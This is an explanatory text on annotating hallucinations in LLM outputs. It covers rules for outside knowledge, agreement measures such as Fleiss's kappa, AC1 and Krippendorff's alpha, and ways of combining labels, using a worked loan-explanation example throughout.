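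Under a lenient rule, annotators treat common knowledge as part of the inputs. This is fairer to explanations that help the reader, but someone has to decide what counts as common knowledge. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo et al., 2025) gives the example of an article in which the golfer Jack Nicklaus wears a green jacket. An LLM wrote that he had won the Masters Tournament. A golf fan who knows that the winner receives a green jacket would read this as a paraphrase, but other readers would see an unsupported claim. Ding and colleagues also re-examined *FaithBench* and found a summary that dated a Booker Prize to 2014, although the passage mentioned only that it was the prize's 46th year. All the original annotators had accepted the summary as consistent.

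Ding and colleagues therefore add a third outcome, which they call Out-Dependent. If *D* is the document, *E* is knowledge of the outside world and *s* is the sentence, the label applies when

D ⊭ s, but D ∪ E ⊨ s

This label applies when a sentence doesn't follow from the document alone but does follow from the document and outside knowledge (*E*) together. Knowledge of the language isn't part of *E*, so annotators don't need this label just to recognise a synonym. For anything else, they have to search the web and record a reliable page that supports the sentence. If they find none and the document doesn't contradict the sentence, they label it Fabricated.

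This changes the loan labels as follows:

| Claim | Strict rule | Lenient rule | Third label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt was the main reason for the refusal. | derivable | derivable | derivable |
| The applicant's debt exceeds 40% of income. | derivable | derivable | derivable |
| Short employment counted against the applicant. | intrinsic | intrinsic | intrinsic |
| The applicant missed two payments last year. | extrinsic | extrinsic | extrinsic |
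| Lenders usually regard such debt as risky. | extrinsic | derivable | needs outside knowledge |
| **Errors** | **3 of 5** | **2 of 5** | **2 of 5, plus 1 set apart** |

One instruction lowers the share of errors from 60% to 40%. An even stricter rule that forbade arithmetic would raise it to 80%. If annotators judged the explanation as a whole, the employment claim would make it fail under every rule. But an explanation with only the first, second and last sentences would fail under the strict rule and pass under the lenient one.

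The last claim also shows why Ding and colleagues were right to require a web page as a source. It is common knowledge that lenders dislike heavy debt, but if "such debt" refers to this applicant's, the claim means that lenders usually regard a debt of about 43% of annual income as heavy, which is less obvious. An annotator allowed to use common sense would probably accept the claim without noticing the difference, while one who had to find a source might not find it.

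A lenient rule must also let the inputs override common knowledge. Many people would assume that short employment hurts a loan application, so a careless annotator could accept the third claim as common sense even though the attributions show the opposite. Ding and colleagues assume in their definitions that the document and outside knowledge never contradict each other. This is reasonable for news but not for explanations of a scoring model, which may well have learned something people don't expect.

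The choice of rule makes a large difference in real data. Ding and colleagues labelled 2,044 sentences from LLM summaries. About 15% contradicted the document or were fabricated, and another 9% were Out-Dependent, so the error rate is about 15% under a lenient rule and roughly 24% under a strict one. For GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model in 2025, the lenient rate was about 6%. Another 16% of its sentences were Out-Dependent or, much more rarely, ambiguous, so the strict rate could be as high as 22%.

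Niu and colleagues labelled strictly, counting unsupported material as an error even if it might be true, but they tagged those cases. The tag applied to 1,928 of their 14,289 error spans (13.5%), and to 33 of the 89 that GPT-3.5 produced when answering questions. Readers who prefer the lenient rule can subtract the tagged spans, whereas they could not recover the strict count from lenient labels. Subtracting all of them would probably excuse some false statements, though, because the tag means only that a statement may be true.

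### One question at a time

Annotators should decide whether a claim follows from the inputs before they consider what type of error it is. Two people may agree that the inputs don't support "the applicant's employment was short" but disagree about whether the error is extrinsic or intrinsic. If they answer these questions separately, their disagreement affects only how errors are divided between the two types, not the overall error rate.

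Ding and colleagues turned the whole sequence into a decision tree. The annotator first decides whether the sentence contains any facts, which excludes lines such as "Would you like to learn more?" The annotator then checks whether the document supports the sentence, and looks for a contradiction or for outside support only if it doesn't. If a sentence has two plausible readings that lead to different labels, the annotator marks it as ambiguous. The annotation software recorded some of the intermediate answers and rejected any final label that didn't fit them.

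### Training and pilots

Written rules don't cover every case, so researchers use pilots to find the gaps. Rashkin and colleagues employed nine full-time annotators and had five judge each item. In a pilot of 50 to 100 items per task, the annotators had to justify every answer in writing. The researchers checked the justifications for recurring mistakes and revised the instructions. Later they settled difficult cases that the annotators had collected, and added the recurring ones to the guidelines.

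Annotation is slow. Annotators spent an average of nearly five and a half minutes on a table caption during the pilot and more than three at the end, when they no longer had to write justifications. The time for news summaries fell from more than eleven minutes to about four and a half. An explanation of a decision that came with a long prompt and a table of attributions could easily take as long.

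Other teams rely more on choosing qualified annotators. Niu and colleagues hired people with degrees in English, communications or a related field. Ding and colleagues used two graduate students who had published on trustworthy AI and had to pass a quiz on difficult cases. Five LLMs then judged the sentences that weren't Out-Dependent or ambiguous, and the students reviewed any label that differed from at least one LLM's. This probably catches careless errors, but it also lets LLMs influence the final labels, which matters if researchers use those labels to test LLMs as judges.

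### Hiding the citations

All these procedures ask annotators whether a source supports a text, and an annotator in a hurry can just say yes. *Evaluating Evidence Attribution in Generated Fact Checking Explanations* (Xing, Baldwin and Lau, 2025) uses a task that is harder to skim. An LLM receives a public claim, such as the claim that Facebook will donate a dollar each time someone shares a photograph of a sick boy, along with a verdict and a numbered list of evidence passages. It then explains why the claim is true or false, citing the passages by number. The researchers pick one passage at random and delete its number from the explanation. Annotators see that passage highlighted and click on every sentence that should cite it, which may be one, several or none.

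The score compares the sentences an annotator chose (*A*) with those that originally cited the passage (*C*):

precision = |A ∩ C| / |A|

recall = |A ∩ C| / |C|

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the LLM cited the passage only in the second sentence, and the annotator chose the second and third sentences. Precision is 1/2, recall is 1 and F1 is 2/3. A high F1 means the LLM put its citations where a reader would expect them.

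Xing and colleagues had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 each explain 100 claims twice, once from passages that people had selected and once from passages the model had selected itself. They recruited annotators on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, and ran nine pilots to find good ones. In the final round, 68 people took part and five judged each item. The researchers mixed in control questions with known answers and removed anyone who got fewer than 70% of them right.

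Each annotator's answer is a set of sentences, which ordinary kappa measures can't handle. Xing and colleagues instead used Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance agreement, and gave partial credit when two annotators' sets overlapped. They describe agreement as moderate to good for the explanations by GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Agreement was lowest for the explanations by Llama 2, which often contained stray citations copied from the prompt.

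GPT-4 did best, with an average F1 of 0.74 when it selected its own passages and 0.63 when people had selected them. The other two models scored between 0.49 and 0.53. GPT-4's results varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 0.3, so readers couldn't reliably recover the citations in many of its explanations.

The paper nevertheless concludes that human-selected passages lead to better explanations. It bases this on a second evaluation, in which LLMs replaced the annotators and checked every passage instead of one per explanation. When GPT-4 judged its own explanations, they scored 0.67 with human-selected passages and 0.60 with passages it had selected itself. Xing and colleagues attribute the reversal to checking every passage. But the human selection also scored higher, by 0.69 to 0.62, when GPT-4 judged one passage per explanation, as the annotators had. For GPT-4's explanations,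 at least, changing the judge seems to matter more than checking every passage.

Masking provides an answer key and makes annotators read each sentence in context, but it can also penalise correct answers. The LLMs were prompted to cite each passage only once, so an annotator who correctly noticed that a second sentence relied on the same passage scored lower on precision.

A more serious limitation is that recovering a citation shows only that a sentence and a passage are related, not that the sentence follows from the passage. If the loan explanation cited its inputs, anyone could match "Short employment counted against the applicant" to the attribution for length of employment, even though that attribution shows the opposite. The remark about lenders would have no citation to hide, so the test wouldn't check whether anything supported it.

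## What does Fleiss's kappa say about the labels?

Annotators who work from the same guidelines label some claims differently. If they often disagree, the hallucination rate depends partly on who did the labelling, so researchers usually report how well their annotators agreed. Fleiss's kappa, which Joseph Fleiss published in 1971, is a standard measure for three or more annotators. It suits labels that have no natural order, such as supported, intrinsic and extrinsic, and it compares the annotators' agreement with the agreement they would reach by chance.

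### Why a percentage isn't enough

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of items on which two annotators agree. The University of York's statistics notes, *Measurement in Health and Disease*, use an invented example to show how this can mislead. Observers A and B each answer "yes" for 20 of 100 cases, and they agree on 80. Observer C also agrees with A on 80, but by answering "no" every time, which C could do without looking at the cases.

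In a study of explanations, C would be an annotator who marks every claim as supported. If a careful colleague finds 80% of the claims supported, the two will agree on 80% of them. Cohen's kappa, a related measure for two annotators, corrects for chance agreement. It is 0.37 for observers A and B but 0 for A and C.

### The calculation on ten claims

Suppose three annotators label ten claims. The table shows how many of them chose each label.

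| Claim | Supported | Extrinsic | Intrinsic | Agreement on the claim (Pᵢ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5, each | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 7 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 8 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 9 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **All 30 labels** | **19** | **7** | **4** | |
| **Share (pⱼ)** | **0.633** | **0.233** | **0.133** | |

The last column is the share of pairs of annotators who agree. Three annotators make three pairs. On claim 6, the two who chose "supported" agree with each other, but neither agrees with the third, so one pair in three agrees. In general, if *n* annotators label each claim and nᵢⱼ of them give claim *i* the label *j*, then

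Pᵢ = Σⱼ nᵢⱼ(nᵢⱼ − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

The mean of these values over all the claims is P, the observed agreement:

P = (7 × 1 + 2 × 1/3 + 1 × 0) / 10 = 0.767

For the agreement expected by chance, Pₑ, imagine that annotators ignore the claims and draw labels at random, in the proportions in the bottom row. Two of them would both draw "supported" with probability 0.633 × 0.633, and likewise for the other labels. Pₑ is therefore the sum of the squared shares:

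Pₑ = 0.633² + 0.233² + 0.133² = 0.473

Kappa is the improvement over chance, divided by the largest improvement possible:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ) = (0.767 − 0.473) / (1 − 0.473) = 0.56

Fleiss's kappa is 1 when the annotators always agree, 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, find kappa easier to interpret in terms of disagreement. Here, pairs of annotators disagreed 23.3% of the time, compared with the 52.7% expected from random labelling. The first figure is 44% of the second, so kappa is 1 − 0.44 = 0.56.

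The formula assumes that all annotators use each label in the same proportions. This is convenient when different people label different claims, as they often do on crowdsourcing sites, but it can hide one unusual annotator. Vanbelle and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which five obstetricians class 20 fetal heart traces as normal or abnormal. Kappa for all five is 0.44. One obstetrician calls 12 traces abnormal, while the others each call between six and nine abnormal. Without that obstetrician, kappa rises to 0.74. Researchers who get a low kappa should therefore compare the annotators pair by pair before they rewrite the guidelines.

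### Merging the error types

Researchers who only want to know whether claims are derivable can merge intrinsic and extrinsic errors into one label. With the merged label, two annotators now agree that claim 10 has an error. P rises to 0.80, but Pₑ also rises, to 0.536, because annotators are more likely to agree by chance with two labels than with three. Kappa is 0.57, almost the same as before.

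Merging labels can even lower kappa. The York notes report a survey that asked children twice whether they had a cough. Merging "no" with "don't know" raised agreement from 73% to 78% but lowered kappa from 0.41 to 0.39. A paper that reports only the percentage after merging makes its annotators look more consistent than they were.

Kappa for each label separately is more informative. The package that Gamer, Lemon and colleagues (2019) document in *Various Coefficients of Interrater Reliability and Agreement* can calculate it by comparing one label with all the others combined. For the ten claims it is 0.57 for "supported", 0.44 for "extrinsic" and 0.71 for "intrinsic". With only ten claims, these values are very weak evidence, since the one for "intrinsic" depends on one unanimous claim and one stray label. In a larger study, they would suggest that the annotators recognised contradictions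 fairly well but were unsure how much outside knowledge to allow.

### When errors are rare

The fewer errors an LLM makes, the harder it is to interpret kappa. Suppose three annotators label 100 claims. All three call 94 claims supported, and for each of the other six, only one annotator reports an error. Pairs of annotators agree 96% of the time, yet kappa is −0.02.

Of the 300 labels, 294 are "supported", a share of 0.98. Chance agreement is therefore 0.98² + 0.02² = 0.9608. The annotators' observed agreement, 0.96, is slightly lower, so kappa is slightly negative.

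Many researchers regard such results as a defect of kappa and report Gwet's AC1 instead, which the statistician Kilem Gwet designed for this situation. It has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. For *k* labels,

Pₑ = Σⱼ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) / (k − 1)

With two labels, this is 2 × 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.0392, so AC1 is (0.96 − 0.0392) / (1 − 0.0392) = 0.96. The agreement expected by chance is 96% under kappa but only 4% under AC1.

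AgreeStat's *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings*, a chapter by Gwet, argues that the way kappa models chance agreement has little to do with how annotators actually label. Some of their agreement may be luck, but surely not all of it, because they read most of the items and had reasons for their labels. This objection is fair, but it doesn't make kappa's low value meaningless. The annotators in the example reported six errors, and each was reported by only one annotator.

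The next table rearranges the same six error labels. Its last column is the probability that a second annotator also reported an error in a claim, given that the first one did. Vanbelle and colleagues call this the proportion of positive agreement.

| Where the six error labels fall | Pairwise agreement | Kappa | AC1 | Error confirmed by a second annotator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six claims, one label each | 96% | −0.02 | 0.96 | 0% |
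| Three claims, two labels each | 98% | 0.49 | 0.98 | 50% |
| Two claims, three labels each | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |

AC1 hardly changes as the annotators go from never finding the same error to always finding it, whereas kappa closely tracks the change. Percentage agreement and AC1 are suitable for estimating how often a second annotator would repeat the label of a typical claim. Kappa and positive agreement are much more useful for judging whether annotators can find errors, which is the purpose of a hallucination study.

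AC1 can be higher when one of the annotators is careless. For the York observers, it is 0.71 for A and B, who both said "yes" to 20 cases, and 0.76 for A and C, although C always said "no".

Researchers can easily dismiss a low kappa that deserves attention. For example, in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017) had three evaluators record whether each of 57 clinical trials had randomised individuals or whole communities. They report 84% agreement, a kappa of 0.04 (in a version of Cohen's measure for several raters) and an AC1 of 0.88. They call the low kappa a paradox and suggest that using AC1 might always be appropriate.

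The evaluators' counts suggest instead that they agreed that nearly all trials randomise individuals, but hardly agreed on which ones don't. One evaluator never chose "community", and the other two chose it four and six times. The 84% must be the share of trials on which all three agreed, 48 of the 57, because AC1 can't be higher than the mean pairwise agreement. At least one evaluator chose "community" for each of the other nine trials, so the two who used the label can have agreed on only one of them.

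Similar results turn up in evaluations of AI systems. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) had two annotators check a model's output, most of which they judged correct. Kappa fell to 0 in some subsets because one annotator gave every item the same label. The paper attributes this to the skewed labels and concludes from AC1 and the percentages that the annotators were reliable. They may well have been, but if an annotator never reports an error, the labels provide no evidence that the annotator can spot one.

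*Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) is a less extreme case. Its annotators answered "yes" to one question only 11.8% of the time, and the paper reports a Fleiss's kappa of 0.411 and an AC1 of 0.846. These figures imply that pairs of annotators agreed about 88% of the time, but that when one annotator answered "yes", a second did too only about 48% of the time. If the question had been whether a claim was an error, the 48% would matter far more to anyone using the labels.

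### Missing labels and ordered scales

Fleiss's kappa in its usual form needs the same number of labels for every claim. If one of three annotators skips a claim, standard software such as the package by Gamer and colleagues drops the claim altogether. Krippendorff's alpha, which Xing and colleagues used, keeps every claim that has at least two labels. It is defined through disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

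Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. With complete, unordered labels, alpha is nearly the same as Fleiss's kappa, differing only by a small correction for sample size. For the ten claims, alpha is 0.57 and kappa is 0.56. Alpha doesn't help with rare errors, because it calculates chance disagreement in almost the same way. In the example with 100 claims, both are −0.02.

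Alpha's advantage appears when many labels are missing. Zapf, Castell and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data*, simulated ratings with known agreement and deleted some at random. When they deleted half, Fleiss's kappa was off by 24% to 26% across their three scenarios, while alpha was off by less than 1%.

That result holds only if the missing labels are missing at random, and in hallucination studies they often aren't. Niu and colleagues had two annotators label every response in *RAGTruth* and added a third review only where the two differed considerably. In this kind of design, the claims with three labels are the hard ones, and alpha can't correct for that. Calculating agreement from the first two labels alone is safer.

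Alpha is also the better choice when labels have an order. Fleiss's kappa treats "fully supported" and "mostly supported" as being as different as "fully supported" and "fabricated", whereas alpha can count near misses as partial agreement. Zapf and colleagues had four pathologists sort 50 breast cancer samples into ten levels of cell growth. They agreed exactly on only 10% of the samples, and Fleiss's kappa was 0.20. Alpha was also 0.20 when it ignored the order of the levels, but 0.81 when it took the order into account, because the pathologists usually chose levels close to each other. The labels supported, intrinsic and extrinsic have no order, so this helps only if a study also grades how serious each error is.

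Ordered scales have their own version of the rare-error problem. In *Multilingual, Multimodal Pipeline for Creating Authentic and Structured Fact-Checked Claim Dataset* (2026), annotators scored LLM-written justifications for fact-checking verdicts from 0 to 10. For coherence, 92% of pairs of scores were within one point of each other, yet alpha was −0.043. The paper attributes this to the narrow range of the scores. If nearly every justification gets about the same score, the small differences that remain are mostly noise. The annotators were right to see little difference between the justifications, but their scores can't show which justifications are more coherent.

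### How high should kappa be?

Many papers take their answer from the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch, who named ranges of kappa in 1977:

| Kappa | Landis and Koch's description |
|---|---|
| 0 or below | poor |
| up to 0.20 | slight |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | fair |
| 0.41 to 0.60 | moderate |
| 0.61 to 0.80 | substantial |
| 0.81 to 1.00 | almost perfect |

By this scale, the ten claims show moderate agreement. But the bands are a convention, and *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch acknowledged they were arbitrary. Krippendorff set a stricter convention, discounting results below 0.67 and accepting firm conclusions only above 0.80.

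Fixed bands also ignore how common the errors are. The York notes derive a formula for two observers who are each right with probability *q*, whatever the true answer, and who make their mistakes independently. If *r* is the true share of items in one category,

κ = r(1 − r) / [q(1 − q) / (1 − 2q)² + r(1 − r)]

For annotators who label 95% of claims correctly, the formula gives the following results:

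| True share of claims with errors | Expected agreement | Expected kappa | Landis and Koch's description |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90.5% | 0.81 | almost perfect |
| 20% | 90.5% | 0.73 | substantial |
| 5% | 90.5% | 0.45 | moderate |
| 2% | 90.5% | 0.25 | fair |

The annotators are equally careful in every row. If they labelled explanations by an old LLM and then by a much better one, their kappa would fall even though they worked the same way. It would rise if the researchers picked explanations likely to contain errors. A kappa from a deliberately difficult benchmark therefore doesn't show how reliable labels on ordinary output are.

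Kappa can stay high even for rare errors, though, if annotators almost never mark a good claim as bad. The formula assumes that they mislabel good claims as often as bad ones. Maynez and colleagues also had their annotators mark repetition in the BBC summaries. For the BERT system, only 8.7% of summaries contained a word that all three annotators marked as repeated, yet kappa was 0.94. A repeated word is easy to recognise, whereas people can reasonably disagree about whether a sentence goes beyond its source.

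Kappa also describes the reliability of individual annotators' labels, but most studies combine those labels, so a mediocre kappa doesn't mean the combined labels are unreliable. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, alpha for a single annotator's grade was 0.571, below Krippendorff's threshold, but the reliability of the panel's average grade was 0.802. The second figure is an intraclass correlation, a measure for numerical scores, so the two aren't strictly comparable.

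### Agreement on words, spans and whole responses

An agreement figure applies only to the unit that the annotators labelled. Maynez and colleagues calculated Fleiss's kappa over the individual words of each summary, with every word counting as faithful, intrinsic or extrinsic. They also report kappas for the later check on whether hallucinated summaries were true:

| Source of the summaries | Faithful, intrinsic or extrinsic | Factuality |
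|---|---|---|
| System that could copy from the article | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| Convolutional system | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| Transformer without pretraining | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| BERT system | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| BBC journalists | 0.71 | not assessed |

The first column falls in Landis and Koch's "substantial" band and the second in "almost perfect". Annotators agreed more about factuality, where they could look things up and had two labels to choose from instead of three. Judging whether an article supports a phrase also leaves more room for interpretation.

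Counting agreement word by word gives long errors more weight. If all three annotators mark the same eight-word phrase, that counts as eight agreements, while a disagreement about a wrong name may count only once. A word-level kappa of 0.70 therefore doesn't show how often the annotators agreed that a summary contained an intrinsic error. It also covers all three labels at once, so it can't show whether the annotators disagreed about what was unsupported or about the type of error.

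The gap in *RAGTruth* between 91.8% agreement on responses and 78.8% on spans is expected, since two people can agree that a response contains an error and still mark different words. In the loan explanation, one annotator might mark the whole sentence "Short employment counted against the applicant" and another only the word "against". They agree that the response and the sentence contain an error, but their marks overlap on only one of the six words. Whether this counts as span-level agreement depends on whether the researchers accept partial overlaps.

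These are raw percentages, but we can estimate a kappa for the responses. In the final labels, 43.1% of responses contained a hallucination. If each annotator found hallucinations at about that rate, chance agreement would be roughly 51% and kappa would be about 0.83. Among GPT-4's responses, 13.7% contained a hallucination. If annotators also agreed on 91.8% of those responses, kappa would be about 0.65. The overall estimate is higher partly because the dataset mixes LLMs that made many errors with LLMs that made few.

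The same estimate doesn't work for spans, because kappa needs a fixed list of items to label. Annotators who mark spans create the items themselves, and there is no natural count of the spans that both left unmarked. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) describes the usual alternative, which treats one annotator's spans as correct and calculates the other's F1, the measure Xing and colleagues used for citations. A study that reports errors per claim should also report agreement per claim, because annotators who mostly agree on whole responses may still disagree a lot about the errors inside them.

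### How precise is a kappa?

A kappa from a sample of claims is an estimate, and another sample would give a different one. A 95% confidence interval shows the range of values reasonably compatible with the data. For the ten claims, a rough calculation gives an interval from about 0.1 to 1.0, so the kappa of 0.56 provides almost no evidence about the annotators. The estimate for the five obstetricians and their 20 traces is somewhat more precise, but the interval around their kappa of 0.44 still runs from 0.20 to 0.67, or from the top of "slight" to "substantial" agreement.

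Zapf and colleagues recommend using the bootstrap to calculate the confidence interval. A computer draws a new sample from the original claims, allowing repeats and keeping all the labels of a claim together. It calculates kappa for the new sample and repeats this, for example 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. When the claims come from explanations, it makes sense to draw whole explanations instead of single claims, because claims in the same text tend to be hard to label for similar reasons.

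The older method's formula is valid only if the true kappa is zero. In Zapf and colleagues' simulations, its intervals missed the true value far too often. For one of the pathologists' judgements, with a kappa of 0.66, the formula gave an interval from 0.55 to 0.78, while the bootstrap gave 0.51 to 0.80. Vanbelle and colleagues warn that much statistical software still uses the formula, so a narrow interval in a paper may come from the software's default setting.

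Narrow intervals require many labelled cases. Vanbelle and colleagues calculate that three raters who agree about 80% of the time need to judge 144 cases to estimate that percentage to within five points, assuming that 35% of the cases are abnormal. Kappa is even harder to estimate precisely when errors are rare, because nearly all the information comes from a handful of claims. The interval that Zec and colleagues report for their kappa of 0.04 covers every possible value, from −1 to 1.

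### Annotators can agree and be wrong

Kappa measures whether annotators give the same labels, not whether the labels are right. Suppose the researchers' key to the loan table reverses the signs, so that a positive attribution appears to count against the applicant. All three annotators would then accept "Short employment counted against the applicant", although the table contradicts it. Because they would all make the same mistake, it would not lower kappa.

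Researchers can also raise agreement by making the guidelines cruder. If annotators had to reject every number that doesn't appear in the inputs, they would hardly ever disagree about numbers, but they would wrongly reject the claim that debt exceeds 40% of income. James points out that oversimplified or biased guidelines can produce high agreement, and that groups of similar experts may share blind spots. Tight deadlines can also raise agreement if everyone makes the same superficial judgement. The original annotators in *FaithBench* shared an oversight when they all accepted the Booker Prize date.

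Low agreement can come from incomplete guidelines as well as from careless annotators. For example, annotators may disagree about the remark on how lenders regard debt only because the guidelines don't say whether common knowledge is allowed.

Researchers can check whether labels are correct by mixing in claims with known answers, as Xing and colleagues did with their control questions. Adding more annotators with the same instructions would not show this. Known answers work well for arithmetic and for the direction of an attribution, which can be checked against the table, but less well for the remark about lenders, because the right label depends on a rule that the researchers chose themselves.

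## How does majority voting turn several labels into one?

When several annotators have labelled the same claim, researchers usually want one final label, so they need a rule for combining the votes. The most common is the majority rule, which gives a claim the label that more than half of the annotators chose. A cautious researcher might instead count a claim as an error if even one annotator flags it, or only if all of them do. Applied to the ten claims used earlier to calculate kappa, these rules give very different results:

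| Rule | Claims that count as not derivable | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| One flag is enough | 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 50% |
| Majority | 7, 8, 9, 10 | 40% |
| Unanimity | 7, 9 | 20% |

The labels are the same in every row, so a hallucination rate is hard to interpret without knowing the rule behind it.

One annotator called claim 10 supported, one extrinsic and one intrinsic, so no label has a majority. But two of the three agreed that the claim isn't derivable, and derivability determines the hallucination rate. It is therefore better to vote on derivability first and on the type of error second. Claim 10 then counts as an error, which gives four errors in ten claims, or 40%. The second vote is a tie, which the researcher can report as "type undecided" without changing the rate. Dropping the claim because no label has a majority would give three errors in nine claims, or 33%.

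The result can also depend on whether annotators vote on individual claims or on whole explanations. Suppose three annotators each find one error in the loan explanation, but each flags a different claim. All three think the explanation fails, but it passes if the votes are counted claim by claim, because no claim has a majority against it.

Published benchmarks combine labels in different ways. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) had annotators label LLM answers to questions about supplied documents. They took a majority vote on each sentence, then gave the whole answer the most severe label given to any of its sentences. Bao and colleagues gave each summary the most severe label any annotator had assigned to any part of it. The disputed loan explanation would pass under the first procedure and fail under the second. Bao and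 colleagues' high hallucination rates are therefore partly due to their strict rule, as well as to their choice of difficult cases.

### When does voting help?

Suppose three annotators each label a claim correctly with probability *q* and make their mistakes independently. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

q³ + 3q²(1 − q)

For *q* = 0.8, this is 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896. Voting with three annotators raises accuracy from 80% to 89.6%, and five annotators would raise it to 94.2%.

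Majority voting detects errors less often than a single annotator does when each annotator is more likely to miss the error than to notice it. Suppose an unsupported claim is so subtle that each annotator notices it with probability 0.4. By the same formula, a majority of three annotators catches it only 35.2% of the time, and a majority of five catches it 31.7% of the time.

A rule that catches more errors also flags more good claims. The next table is for hypothetical annotators who each wrongly flag a good claim 5% of the time. The last column shows the result of applying each rule to 100 claims, ten of which contain a subtle error.

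| Rule | Chance of catching a subtle error | Chance of flagging a good claim | Expected number of flagged claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single annotator | 40% | 5% | 8.5 |
| One flag in three is enough | 78.4% | 14.3% | 20.7 |
| Majority of three | 35.2% | 0.7% | 4.2 |
| Unanimity of three | 6.4% | 0.01% | 0.7 |

The true number is ten, so the majority rule gives less than half the true count and the one-flag rule gives about twice the true count. The single annotator's count is closest, but only because the misses and false alarms roughly cancel out. More than half of the claims this annotator flags are good.

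A catch rate of 0.4 may be too optimistic. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) studied chatbot answers to medical questions, which annotators checked section by section. Individual annotators found only about 20% of the errors in the final reference labels, most of which came from a later review. All the annotators of a section agreed 77% of the time, but they unanimously marked an error in only six sections. Grounding errors may be easier to find than the factual errors in this study, which annotators can't always check against a supplied text. But both tasks require annotators to spot a wrong phrase in a long, mostly correct text, which is difficult.

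Voting also helps less when annotators make the same mistakes. If each of three annotators is still right 80% of the time, but half of their mistakes come from a misreading they all share, such as taking a positive attribution to count against the applicant, the majority is right 86.9% of the time instead of 89.6%. If they shared all their mistakes, the majority would be right 80% of the time, the same as a single annotator.

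Chen and colleagues' results suggest that annotators tend to make the same mistakes. After two rounds of training, their annotators were right about 77% of the time individually and 89% of the time when two of them agreed. If there were only two possible labels and mistakes were independent, two annotators who agreed would be right about 92% of the time. The study used four labels, which should raise that figure, because people who err independently often choose different wrong labels. A shared misreading of the guidelines could explain the shortfall, but so could differences in difficulty, since everyone is more likely to get the harder sentences wrong.

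### Asking an adjudicator

Instead of counting votes, researchers can ask an adjudicator, usually an expert or a senior annotator, to settle disputed claims. An adjudicator can accept a minority label when the reasoning behind it is correct. For example, two annotators might reject "The applicant's debt exceeds 40% of income" because the table doesn't contain "40%", while the third correctly accepts it after dividing debt by income.

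Annotators can also settle disagreements through discussion. Bao and colleagues' annotators first worked alone, then discussed the labels they disagreed on, and were encouraged to keep any label they were confident in. Agreement was sometimes as low as zero in the first round and rose considerably in the second. Bao and colleagues take this as a sign that even experienced people miss hallucinations. Some annotators may also have given in to a persuasive colleague, but it's impossible to tell from the agreement figures.

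Reviewing only disputed claims misses errors that no annotator noticed. If two annotators each have an independent 40% chance of noticing an error, both miss it 36% of the time, and because they agree, nobody reviews the claim. Chen and colleagues' first round had this weakness because two annotators labelled each sentence and two more joined only if the first two disagreed. If fewer than three of the four agreed, another two voted.

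Cecil and Freedman reduced the problem by having an LLM nominate further sections for review, including many that no annotator had flagged. Medical experts and professional fact-checkers then reviewed 834 sections and judged that most contained errors. But these adjudicators also disagreed with each other. When two reviewed the same section, medical experts agreed 81% of the time and fact-checkers 67%. The adjudicators also saw the comments behind each flag, which could have swayed them, and they sometimes counted missing information as an error, which the original section labels didn't cover. Their decisions are probably better than the original labels, but they aren't definitive.

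### Giving some annotators more weight

A majority vote gives a careful annotator and a careless one equal weight. Suppose one annotator is right 95% of the time and two others are each right 60% of the time. If they err independently, their majority is right 81.6% of the time, so the researcher would get more accurate labels by using only the first annotator's.

Dawid and Skene published a method in 1979 for estimating annotators' accuracy without knowing the right answers. It starts with provisional labels, such as those from a majority vote, and uses them to estimate how often each annotator confuses one label with another. It then recalculates the probable label of every claim, giving more weight to annotators who seem reliable, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

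Because the method estimates misses and false alarms separately, it can treat a flag as stronger evidence than a pass. Take the annotators from the table above, who notice 40% of subtle errors and wrongly flag 5% of good claims, and assume that one claim in ten contains such an error. The probability that a claim is wrong is then:

| Flags from three annotators | Probability of an error |
|---|---|
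| 0 | 3% |
| 1 | 26% |
| 2 | 82% |
| 3 | 98% |

A majority vote would accept every claim with only one flag, although about a quarter of these claims are wrong. An adjudicator's time is best spent on the single-flag claims.

Chen and colleagues used the Dawid–Skene model to choose annotators. After the first round, they removed several who scored poorly under the model, then had three of the remaining annotators label each sample in the other two-thirds of the data.

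The basic model assumes that annotators' mistakes are independent given the true label. If most annotators misread the attributions in the same way, the model will estimate that they are accurate and give less weight to the one who read the table correctly.

### Keeping the share of votes

Researchers can also publish how the annotators split, along with the majority decision. *SemEval-2025 Task 3* (Vázquez, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) does this for Mu-SHROOM, a competition in detecting hallucinations in 14 languages. At least three annotators compared each LLM answer with Wikipedia and highlighted the smallest stretches of text that would have to change to make the answer correct. For every character, the dataset gives the share of annotators who highlighted it and whether that share exceeds 50%.

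Here is how this would work for the loan explanation if one annotator highlighted the whole sentence about employment, another "counted against" and a third only "against":

| Text | Share of annotators | Majority decision |
|---|---|---|
| "Short employment" | 1/3 | not marked |
| "counted" | 2/3 | hallucination |
| "against" | 3/3 | hallucination |
| "the applicant" | 1/3 | not marked |

The majority decision hides the fact that everyone objected to "against" but only two people objected to "counted".

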